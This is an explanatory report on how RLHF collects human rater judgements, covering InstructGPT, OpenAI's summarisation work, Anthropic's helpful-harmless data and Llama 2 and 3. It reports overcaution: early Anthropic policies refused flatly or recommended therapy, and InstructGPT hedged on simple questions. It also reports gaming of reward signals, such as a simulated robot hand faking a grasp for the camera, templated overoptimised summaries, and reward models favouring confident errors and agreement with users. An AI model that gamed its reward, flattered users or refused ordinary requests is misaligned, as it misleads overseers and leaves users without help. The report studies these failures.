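# Human raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how their judgements are collected, and what happens when they cannot check the answer

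## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Paid workers compare or score the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts the workers would rate highly. Companies call these workers AI trainers, labelers, annotators or contractors; this report calls them all raters. OpenAI's ChatGPT made RLHF famous in 2022, and it remains one stage in the training of chatbots. The method works only to the extent that raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is easy for a short poem and much harder for a long computer program.

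### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works with tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far, and repeating that step produces text. Developers build this ability in pretraining, when they feed the model web pages, books and code and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

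A pretrained model holds a great deal of information, but it only continues documents. Lambert's example is the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued it with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in a full sentence, added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

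This further training, on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data, is called fine-tuning. It is needed because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Training the model to copy good human answers narrows the gap but does not close it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this is because imitation training does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym, and because it pushes the model to reproduce the weak examples in its data along with the strong ones.

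### Judging instead of demonstrating

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Researchers call the program's way of choosing actions its policy, and in RLHF the policy is the language model. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so someone has to supply the reward.

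In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human judgements to learn a reward function for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which they preferred, or said the two were equal or impossible to compare. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. A neural network learned a reward function that fitted these choices, the policy trained on that reward, and the contractors then compared new clips of its behaviour.

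With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning trained on the true reward in the robotics tasks. The Atari results, from 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of their time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, reports that its staff spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

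The paper's first stated aim was to handle tasks "for which we can only *recognize* the desired behavior". The founding assumption of RLHF is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. If it holds, people can train a system to do things they cannot do themselves. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated this assumption explicitly for "many tasks" in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where "easier" means less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. They expected the assumption to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Asking for an explanation helps only if the reader can tell a sound explanation from a plausible one.

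In the 2017 experiments, training on human feedback failed to produce a policy that could beat the first level of the Atari game Qbert. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this was because short clips of the game were confusing and difficult to evaluate.

### The three steps

Ouyang and colleagues described the method that became standard for language models. Raters first write ideal answers, called demonstrations, to a sample of prompts. Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model to imitate these answers, which produces a starting model that answers questions instead of continuing documents.

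Then raters make comparisons: they see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, typically a copy of the starting model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for each answer. The link between choices and numbers is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and ties the chance of winning a comparison to the difference in scores:

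P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. As in chess, only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and developers fix the zero point by convention.

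Training adjusts the reward model to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −ln P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

which is close to zero when the reward model gave a high probability to the rater's actual choice and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 73 prefer A. If the reward model gives A a probability p of winning, the average loss is −(0.73 ln p + 0.27 ln(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 0.73. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap in reward gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. The average loss at that gap is 0.58, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5. Doubling the gap to 1.99 raises the loss to 0.67, because the model is now overconfident in A and incurs a large loss on each of the 27 votes for B.

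The gap of 0.99 measures how lopsided the vote was but doesn't show why. Perhaps A is slightly better and most raters noticed, or A is far better and some raters were careless, or A is wrong but reads well. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which raises the gap implied by the same 73 votes out of 100 to about 1.13. Real projects rarely have 100 votes on a pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one, which leaves the reward model to infer the proportions from many similar pairs.

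Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in the early work) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

reward = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the current policy, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs, so an answer that had become 1,000 times more probable than at the start lost about 0.35 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon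 and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and to keep answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a simpler method that pursues the same objective with the same comparisons, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. A change of variables turns the Bradley-Terry loss into a loss on the language model's probabilities, so developers can train the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

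Training recipes have many more stages now than they did in 2022. Lambert describes effort shifting towards problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave.

### What each form of feedback records

A comparison is one of several ways to collect a judgement, and each has its own price.

| Form | What the rater does | What it records | Cost |
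|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers | Which is better, but not whether either is good | Seconds for a short clip, minutes for a text |
| Ranking | Puts several answers in order | Every pairwise choice within the set | More reading per task, less per pair |
| Rating | Scores one answer on a fixed scale | An absolute level of quality | One answer to read, but scores are hard to keep consistent |
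| Edit | Changes the answer to improve it | Where a fault lies and how to mend it | The rater must be able to mend it |
| Written comment | Describes strengths and faults in words | Reasons | Slow to write and hard to turn into a reward |

The main argument for comparisons is consistency. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the robotics tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to exact numerical scores, though in the Atari games neither was consistently better. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the same course that almost everyone now trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

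The cost of collecting comparisons depends mostly on how much raters have to read. Christiano and colleagues priced 5,000 comparisons of video clips at about $36, which is five hours at the US minimum wage. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours for about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, or at least roughly two minutes each. Their raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, because this brought out ambiguities that a reader who knew the post would miss. Ranking several answers at once produces more pairs from the same reading. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, although pairs from a single ranking overlap so much that they carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert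 puts a small commercial contract with a data vendor at about $500,000.

Comparisons also discard information. Some projects ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a win or loss before training. The record also doesn't show how good either answer is, so a choice between two broken programs is recorded in the same way as a choice between two working ones. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be incorrect.

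Edits and comments record more of what the rater noticed. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries with minimal edits and used the results to test their reward models. The larger model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. But a rater who has to repair an answer, or explain what is wrong with it, does some of the work of writing one, which judging was meant to avoid.

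### Quality, verdict and prediction

This process involves three quantities that can differ. Real quality is how good an answer is, such as whether a program runs correctly or a summary is faithful to the post. The rater's verdict is what a person concludes about the answer in the time available. The reward model's prediction is a numerical estimate of that verdict, and the policy trains only on this estimate.

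Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project on training language models from human feedback in which raters approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon's team responded by giving raters detailed instructions, setting up a shared chat room and constantly monitoring how often raters and researchers agreed. This was possible because the researchers could read a Reddit post and judge the summary themselves.

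Training can widen the gap between the reward model's predictions and raters' judgements. A reward model learns from a limited sample of answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any in the sample. Overoptimisation is training so hard against the reward model that its scores rise while real quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced it deliberately by training a series of policies increasingly hard against an early reward model and asking raters to compare the output with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse even as the predicted preference stayed high. One heavily trained policy summarised a post about a work computer with "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons" and ended with "pls halp". Eventually, the reward model's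 scores became negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more finely by replacing the raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and policies then trained against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed the curve

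R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the penalty constant). The score climbs, peaks and then declines. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The drift penalty did less than its standing as the main defence would suggest: in these experiments it acted like stopping the training early, with no measurable gain in gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods of the direct preference optimisation type, with GPT-4's verdicts as the yardstick.

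Collecting more comparisons improves the model only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by at most about 41%. Letting K grow faster than ln M risks overoptimisation.

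Both of these gold-model experiments define quality as the gold model's verdict, so that verdict cannot be wrong. Any noise that Aouad and colleagues add to the gold model's choices is random. The curves therefore show how well a reward model can stand in for its raters, but not what happens when most raters make the same mistake.

OpenAI's 2017 post gives an example of raters misjudging what they saw on video. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which only looked like a grasp. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have trained the reward model to predict the raters' error more accurately. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

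## Forty contractors and InstructGPT

The researchers who drew white lines for the robot could see whether it had grasped the object. OpenAI's next projects asked raters to judge text, first summaries of Reddit posts and then responses to almost anything a customer might type. The second project produced InstructGPT in 2022, a set of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model. Ouyang and colleagues published their hiring criteria, parts of their instructions, pictures of the labelling form and the size of each dataset, so readers can follow the data from the rater to the model.

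### Hiring and screening

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Customers' prompts sometimes involved sensitive or controversial subjects, so the researchers wanted raters who would notice harmful answers and understood how different groups might react.

Candidates took a screening test with four parts. They flagged sensitive passages in a set of prompts and answers, ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote their own answers to a few sensitive prompts. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group. It made the final choice subjectively, with rough cutoffs of 75% agreement with the researchers on both flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 from the researchers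 for the written answers.

Three of the four parts therefore judged raters against the researchers' own judgement, and no part tested knowledge of a subject such as medicine or programming. OpenAI generally told raters to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked. Some raters still used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak.

Nineteen raters answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree, though none had a doctorate. None of them disagreed that the pay was fair.

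### Instructions that changed between training and evaluation

Most prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models. OpenAI warned them in a notice there that it might train on their text. Raters classed about 46% of the prompts used for comparisons as open-ended writing, 12% as general questions and 11% as brainstorming. Code made up a tiny minority.

OpenAI asked raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer does what the user meant, in clear language and without rambling. A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise instead of calling the reason unclear. A harmless answer causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people and no damage to property, institutions or the environment.

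These criteria can conflict. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, raters could still rate an answer higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the evaluation order reflects what they really care about, but training on it would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

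The reward model therefore learned a different standard from the one applied in the final evaluations. The samples show the effect on the policy. When the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the largest InstructGPT model replied with a paragraph of tips. Ouyang and colleagues write that this tendency to follow harmful instructions is perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

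OpenAI told raters to reward answers that showed an awareness of uncertainty. The researchers suspected that raters came to favour hedging as a result, and that the reward model learned this preference. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably just explode.

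### From the labelling form to the reward model

The labelling form had two stages. In the first, raters gave each answer its own overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. One question covered hallucination (invented information), but none covered whether a program ran or a calculation was right. OpenAI had dropped an earlier question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because it forced raters to speculate about how somebody might use the text.

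Raters then ranked all the answers to the prompt from best to worst, with ties where two seemed about equally good. These rankings trained the reward model. Raters ranked up to nine answers at once. Nine answers form 36 pairs, so comparing each pair separately would have meant reading 72 answers instead of nine.

The drawback is that the pairs overlap. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows without another judgement. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking without ties carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, compared with 36 bits for 36 independent choices. A rater who misjudges one answer can also get all eight of its pairs wrong.

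This caused trouble in training. The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so each answer could appear in up to eight separate updates during a single pass. The reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular answers in its training data at the expense of patterns that would carry over to new ones. The researchers solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example with an average loss:

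loss = −(1/C) Σ ln P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

Here C is the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2 for K answers. The sum runs over all the pairs, and P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Dividing by C stops a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. The change also saved computing time, because the reward model could score each answer once and reuse that score in every pair that included it.

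The three stages of training used different sets of prompts:

| Stage | Prompts from raters | Prompts from customers | Total | What raters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An ideal answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing; the reward model scored the answers |

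These are the training sets, and OpenAI kept further prompts aside for validation. The 33,207 rankings correspond to between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers discarded ties. The raters wrote less than the number of demonstrations implies. They had to write many of the early prompts, because customers seldom gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions. Raters often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, which OpenAI then recombined into several training prompts. Most of the demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens on prompts that raters had written.

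Even short demonstrations could be wrong. Two of the five printed in the paper's appendix contain factual errors. One rater, working from an article in which weekly unemployment claims rose from 866,000 to 870,000, gave the first figure as 860,000. Anyone with the article can catch that error. Another rater, explaining why stress makes the chest feel tight, wrote that the vagus nerve tells the organs to pump blood faster and stop digesting. The vagus nerve slows the heart and stimulates digestion, but a reader needs to know some physiology to notice the mistake.

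### How often raters agreed

The training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same two companies, who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group agreed more often, 77.3% of the time, with a margin of 1.3 points, so the screening was not needed for consistency. Agreement is a limited measure, since two raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

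The researchers also tested whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular people. They divided the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. So the predictions carried over well within the team. But everyone on it had passed the same screening and worked under the same researchers, and the test compared predictions only with raters' choices, not with an independent record of which answers were correct.

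### The summarisation project of 2020

Many of these practices came from Stiennon and colleagues, whose raters compared summaries of under 48 tokens each, written for Reddit posts. The task was much narrower than InstructGPT's, and the researchers supervised it closely. They made many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions. During paid training, new raters sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI paid by the hour, kept the raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement, and dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which revealed disagreements that researchers then discussed in office hours and occasional video calls.

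On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed.

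When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice among three raters, agreement with researchers also rose, from 72% to 77%. They still usually paid for one label per pair, because the same budget then covered more pairs. They also tried cleaning the data, but removing the labels that raters were less confident about made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement did not help.

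Close supervision of the raters proved useful when they unexpectedly scored the first three sentences of news articles higher than the human-written highlights that researchers in the field used as reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues reviewed a sample of these judgements. In 20 of 143 cases, the raters had favoured the opening sentences by three points or more on a seven-point scale. In 13 of those 20, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they included information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably and that the highlights were at fault. They could settle the question by reading the articles, but raters of medical advice or long programs have no check that simple.

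### A small model that raters preferred to a large one

The summarisation project also produced an early version of InstructGPT's best-known result. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compared each model's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written. They preferred the model's summaries 61% of the time when the model had 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on human feedback, and 43% of the time when it was ten times larger but had only imitated human summaries.

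The difference in size was even greater with InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues compared the two indirectly, by measuring how often each model's answers beat those of a third, a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. The small InstructGPT won more often. In a direct comparison of the two largest models, raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to steer it towards following instructions. Raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, so pleasing users through feedback took far less computing than training a bigger model.

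Much of that advantage came from answering the question at all. In one example, the researchers showed both large models a short program and asked what the list named C was for. GPT-3 continued the text with four multiple-choice options, though it answered the question in about half of its attempts. InstructGPT wrote a fluent paragraph about storing binomial coefficients, which Ouyang and colleagues note "isn't quite correct". A rater would reasonably prefer that explanation to a list of options, and the reward model would then be trained on a comparison in which the flawed answer won.

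InstructGPT's results were more mixed on truthfulness than on rater preference. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 overall. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter version. Raters had preferred it to a GPT-3 model a hundred times larger, but it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

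InstructGPT's accuracy improved most clearly on tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising a supplied text. Raters found invented information in 21% of its answers to these tasks, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Raters are also best placed to judge answers to these tasks, because they have the source in front of them.

Tests with an answer key revealed a loss of skill that raters' preferences barely reflected. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the largest GPT-3 scored about 70 out of 100 when its prompt included worked examples. Reinforcement learning on the reward model alone lowered the score to 52. Ouyang and colleagues restored it to 70 by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and the released results for InstructGPT use this version. Raters' preferences, which OpenAI was training for, barely differed between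 the two versions. Customers rarely sent prompts like those in SQuAD, so the raters had few chances to see the loss.

### Pushing the reward model too far

The summarisation project's final policies were 14 and 18 units of KL divergence from their starting models, while the overoptimised policy that wrote "pls halp" was about 250 units away. Its summaries followed a single template in which somebody stubbornly puts something off, this harms their progress, and the summary ends with a plea for change. It turned a post by a man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics into a complaint about a "28yo dude" postponing his hobby. Stiennon and colleagues observe that the summaries still reflected the rough gist of the posts.

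Their tests of the final reward models suggest that the plea may have come from a pattern in the training data. They took good summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one about a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of the training posts concerned relationships, where a request for advice is a natural ending. The reward model had probably learned to associate that ending with good summaries, and a policy optimised hard enough against it would have learned to use that ending.

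InstructGPT also needed a penalty to limit drift. Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and asked people to rate the results. Ratings were poor with no penalty and with a coefficient of 2, which kept the policy too close to its starting point. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Tuning the penalty this way works when people can see that the answers have become worse, as any reader of the "pls halp" summaries could.

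### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with people who worked on the task full-time, and they say that the team was clearly not representative of everyone who would use the models. The raters and customers mostly spoke English, and more than 96% of the data was in English. To save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, so it was usually impossible to tell from the data which prompts the raters disagreed on. Even when disagreements are known, following the average judgement might be wrong. For text that affects a minority group, Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters who belong to that group.

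The raters also had to infer what each user wanted, because they had not written the customers' prompts and could not see where the answers would be used. The researchers influenced those inferences through their instructions and their replies to questions in a shared chat room. Customers influenced them too through the prompts they submitted, and for most of the project OpenAI chose its customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees. A customer's aims can differ from those of the people who use its product. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible.

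## Weekly batches at Anthropic and Meta, and specialist raters at Nvidia

InstructGPT's raters mostly ranked answers to prompts that customers had written, and had to guess what those customers wanted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had its raters hold their own conversations with a model, so they judged answers to their own requests. It then kept giving them newer versions of the model to judge. Meta ran the same cycle on a much larger scale for Llama 2, collecting comparisons continuously.

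### Open-ended chats at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the project in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A rater typed a message, read two answers, chose one and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Raters could ask for help with any task the model could attempt in text, such as editing a document or talking through a decision.

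Anthropic ran two versions of this task with opposite instructions. For the helpfulness data, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the red-teaming data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. In training, the less harmful answer counted as the better one.

The reversed instruction let raters explore how badly the model could behave, but each choice steered the conversation towards something worse, so the later turns contained few good replies to harmful requests. A flat refusal was enough to score well, and some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but their data contained almost no examples of this. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness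 prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised other developers to have raters choose the better answer in both tasks. Keeping the two datasets separate proved useful later, when Anthropic trained the initial models for *Constitutional AI* (2022) on helpfulness data alone and then taught them harmlessness by another method.

Anthropic screened its raters lightly. It recruited experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later hired others through Upwork. About 20 people produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers read samples of workers' conversations and kept the people whose writing was sophisticated and varied, expecting good writers to be good judges too. They did not filter anyone by agreement rate. When they later compared labels on about 320 pairs, researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time. The figure in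 OpenAI's summarisation project, which involved a narrower task, was 77%.

Anthropic tried having raters review each other's conversations. Raters who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because choosing between two answers was harder. Dismissing raters for low agreement would therefore have removed some of the people who asked the hardest questions.

The instructions warned that the model invented facts, statistics and websites, and asked raters to check specific claims. But raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered in seconds by trying them. Anthropic published the helpfulness data, and other researchers have since relabelled parts of it and found that it favours answers that match the user's views.

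### Why old comparisons go stale

Collecting raters' judgements repeatedly guards against overoptimisation. As training moves the policy away from the answers in the existing data, the reward model has to extrapolate, and its scores become less reliable.

Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This test detects errors specific to one half of the data, but not a mistake that raters made throughout, because both reward models would have learned it.

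A reward model can also misjudge an unfamiliar answer when no reinforcement learning is involved. Bai and colleagues wrote two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was long and fluent but gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward model scored the second much higher. The researchers suggest this happened because its training data contained only answers written by models, none of them quite like the second reply.

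Their remedy was to give raters the latest policy, add the new comparisons to the old ones, train a new reward model and a new policy, and repeat. They did this roughly weekly for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data varied. The full dataset came from three kinds of model:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
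|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| The starting model, with a reward model choosing the best of several attempts (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning and updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

Accuracy here means how often the reward model predicted the rater's choice on comparisons kept out of training. It fell as the answers improved, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

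Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh data helped only because it added volume. They trained two policies from equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons, about 44,000 each. One set came entirely from the starting model, and the other drew equally on all three sources. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Fresh comparisons supply raters' judgements where the reward model had been extrapolating, so they correct it only where the raters can tell which new answer is better.

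### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for the chat version of the model, almost nine times as many as Anthropic. The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. The first contained 5,561 and the last 249,356, as Meta took on more raters and the existing ones became faster.

Meta's raters wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the model. Meta separated helpfulness from safety, as Anthropic had, and trained a reward model for each. Its safety raters also wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, but they chose the better answer, and Meta left out any comparison in which a rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

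Candidates had to pass four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Two others measured how closely candidates agreed with Meta's judgements; in one, they had to match Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the last, they wrote answers for Meta to assess. None of the four tested programming or any other specialist subject.

Meta stopped collecting handwritten demonstrations after 27,540. Its researchers had examined 180 of them and found that the model's own answers were often as good, so they moved their budget towards having raters compare answers rather than write them.

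Meta still needed its older data after collecting newer data. For most versions of the chat model, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one that the reward model scored highest. The third version was trained only on answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta solved this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

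Improvements in the models also made the raters' work harder. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs they considered almost equal rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell.

### Strength of preference and the margin

Meta could track this change because each rater also recorded the strength of the preference. The chosen answer could be significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Touvron and colleagues tested each reward model on comparisons of its own type that they had kept out of training, where guessing would score 50%:

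| Strength of preference | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The reward models did little better than guessing on near-ties. Raters also agreed with each other less often on these pairs, so there was less of a pattern to learn. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on pairs with a clear difference matters most for improving the language model.

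They also used the strength of preference in training. The ordinary loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Meta subtracted a margin m from that gap, and made m larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)))]

Meta tried two sets of margins. The small set used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four levels, and the large set used 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Suppose a rater marked the chosen answer significantly better, and the reward model scores it 1 point above the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. Subtracting the small margin of 1 leaves a gap of 0 and a loss of 0.69. Subtracting the large margin of 3 leaves a gap of −2 and a loss of 2.13, so the reward model incurs a heavy penalty even though it ranked the answers correctly. The pressure to widen the gap (the slope of the loss) is also about 3.3 times as strong as it would be without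 a margin. To bring the loss back to 0.31, the reward model would have to score the chosen answer 4 points above the rejected one.

The margin improved the helpfulness reward model's accuracy only slightly, from an average of 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. On pairs where one answer was rated significantly better, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the small margin and 80.7% with the large one. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, which concerned Touvron and colleagues because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

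Strength of preference measures how sure a rater is, not whether the rater is right. If a rater marks a fluent but broken program as significantly better than a plain working one, the margin makes the reward model learn that mistake more strongly.

Meta dropped the margin for its next model because the benefit shrank as the dataset grew. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that no standard way of using preference strength has emerged.

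### Editing the better answer in Llama 3

For Llama 3, Meta kept the four levels but used them to filter the comparisons, training only on pairs in which the rater had found one answer better or significantly better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new comparisons. Meta trained the reward model on the pairs kept from all rounds so far, and trained the policy, using direct preference optimisation, mainly on those from the latest batches.

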